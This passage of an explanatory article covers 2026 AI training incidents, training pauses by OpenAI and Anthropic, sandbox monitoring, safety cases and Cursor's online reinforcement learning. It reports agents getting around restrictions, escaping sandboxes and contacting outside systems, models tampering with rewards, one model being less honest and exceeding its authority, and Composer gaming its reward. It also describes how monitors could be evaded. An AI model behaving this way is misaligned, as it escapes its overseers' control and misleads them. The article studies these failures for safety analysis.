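Some evidence supports the first explanation, since the model was worse at remembering instructions in long tasks and training on that ability helped. But forgetting can't explain the workaround in the second incident, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the safeguard. It was competent and apparently aware of the restriction, so this failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation or a faulty reward than to lost competence.

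Developers with access to the training records could run several checks, but no single check would settle the question, because a reward for persistence might affect the agent's behavior only once a task becomes long and difficult.

| Check | Result suggesting that long tasks were unfamiliar | Result suggesting that training rewarded the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task at different lengths | Violations per step rise with length | Violations per step stay about the same |
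| Restate the restriction just before the obstacle | The agent obeys | The agent still works around it |
| Score the failed attempt with the training reward | Low score | High score |
| Search training records for similar workarounds | Few or none | Many, and they earned reward |

Developers could check whether testing was also at fault by lengthening the old tests and seeing whether the old model fails them. OpenAI has not published such results for the July case.

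Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence about rewards, though for different models. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

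The comparison with the model's earlier version makes it likely that the extra training caused the change. But Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the faulty environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary training mixture. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

Ordinary training mixtures contain faulty environments. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It put them back into use only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

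In an earlier case, in February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had learned the habit through reward in environments that did mention a reviewer, then carried it over to others. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

### The pauses of 2026

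Most of the later pauses affected models still in training.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training had resumed, but some environments remained paused |
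| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Planned for January |

The August pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company does not plan to release it.

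OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. The monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 steps in that hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them.

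When OpenAI restarted the largest run, it also reported a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very hard hacking tasks and checking whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do this in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change in training helped.

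Anthropic's August pause followed incidents in which its models gained access to real computers during outside tests of hacking ability, because the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. For its training environments, the company built a monitor that detects attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. It had to adapt the design so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading the monitor. This is a version of the earlier problem that interruptions change what an agent learns.

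On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted staff three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run, even though its reward already penalised such behaviour. A penalty can discourage further attempts, but it can't undo contact already made with an outside system. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead links the training pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer.

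In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those it had just paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning. Its tests had caught this regression before release, unlike the long-running model's misbehaviour.

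### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown faults and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and disconnected its research systems from the internet.

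METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

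OpenAI continued to release models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarised an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. Neither company had announced a general halt.

Anthropic's delay in November affected pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company did not attribute the delay to an incident and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*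 (2026).

### What a pause in training can and can't stop

Pausing training delays an agent's next version but, unlike withdrawing the agent, leaves the current version in use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public services ran normally during the September pause, so if the models behind them had shared the fault, the pause would not have protected their users. OpenAI would have had to restrict those models or replace them, as it did when it rolled back GPT-4o.

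A language-model agent in training may run real commands on computers that turn out to have internet access. Pausing its training then also serves as an emergency stop, because it keeps the agent from affecting outside systems. A robot trained entirely in a simulator does not need an emergency stop, because simulated collisions are harmless.

A training pause is easier to justify than withdrawal in one respect, because nobody immediately loses a service. The burden falls mainly on the developer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A pause can also delay the retraining that would make a deployed model safer. OpenAI limited this delay in August by moving safety and alignment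 work to its secured systems first.

Developers also have to set conditions for restarting training. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that both companies were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping. Two weeks may be enough time to repair a network but not to establish why a model tried to get past it.

### Safety cases before large training runs

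OpenAI has proposed that developers make a written argument for safety before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

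OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up environments that reward cheating, use copies of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, and store records where nobody can alter them. They should also keep the model's written reasoning away from the programs that score the model. If the reasoning affected the reward, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly.

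A developer might defend a training run with four claims:

1. The model will rarely try to leave its sandbox.
2. If it tries, the sandbox will usually hold.
3. If the sandbox fails, the monitor will alert staff.
4. Staff will stop the agent before it does serious harm.

Suppose the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 50. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 5,000 leads to an unnoticed escape. But if every method that defeats the sandbox also hides the agent from the monitor, one attempt in 100 does.

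The evidence on independence is mixed. OpenAI's attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity, but METR and Redwood's discovery shows that hiding from the monitor was at least possible for a time.

A safety case for training also has to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Smaller runs and earlier copies provide evidence, but a more capable model may find ways out that they could not. Updating the case during the run would help if someone has the authority to stop the run when the new evidence is bad. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. These are the company's own reviews, a weakness the proposal shares with Waymo's decisions to return its cars to freeways.

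### Learning from live software users

Some developers continue reinforcement learning on real work, as robot makers do with their fleets. Cursor applied this first to Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

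0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The option to show nothing works like the rewards for stopping described earlier.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because data from an old version reflects choices the new one might not make. Cursor so released an updated model and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer bad ones.

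In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar system for Cursor's Composer, which can run commands and edit whole projects. After the simulated training, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It checks the new version for significant declines on a set of tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

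Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users, which is a good design. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, though, and the company measured them itself and published no margins of error.

Frequent releases also make small declines hard to catch. Suppose each release lowers Composer's success rate by 0.2 percentage points, too little for one round of tests to detect. At nearly five releases a day, the success rate would fall by about 29 points in a month if developers compared each version only with the one before. They would catch the decline much sooner by comparing every release with a fixed older version.

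Live training also gave Composer new ways to exploit its reward. Cursor initially discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits.

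Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who want working code will notice when they don't get it. This argument is persuasive for faults that users see quickly, but weaker for security holes discovered months later and for flattery, which users may reward, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But a user who sees only the result may approve it without knowing that the agent got around a restriction, and training on that approval would make the agent more likely to do it again.
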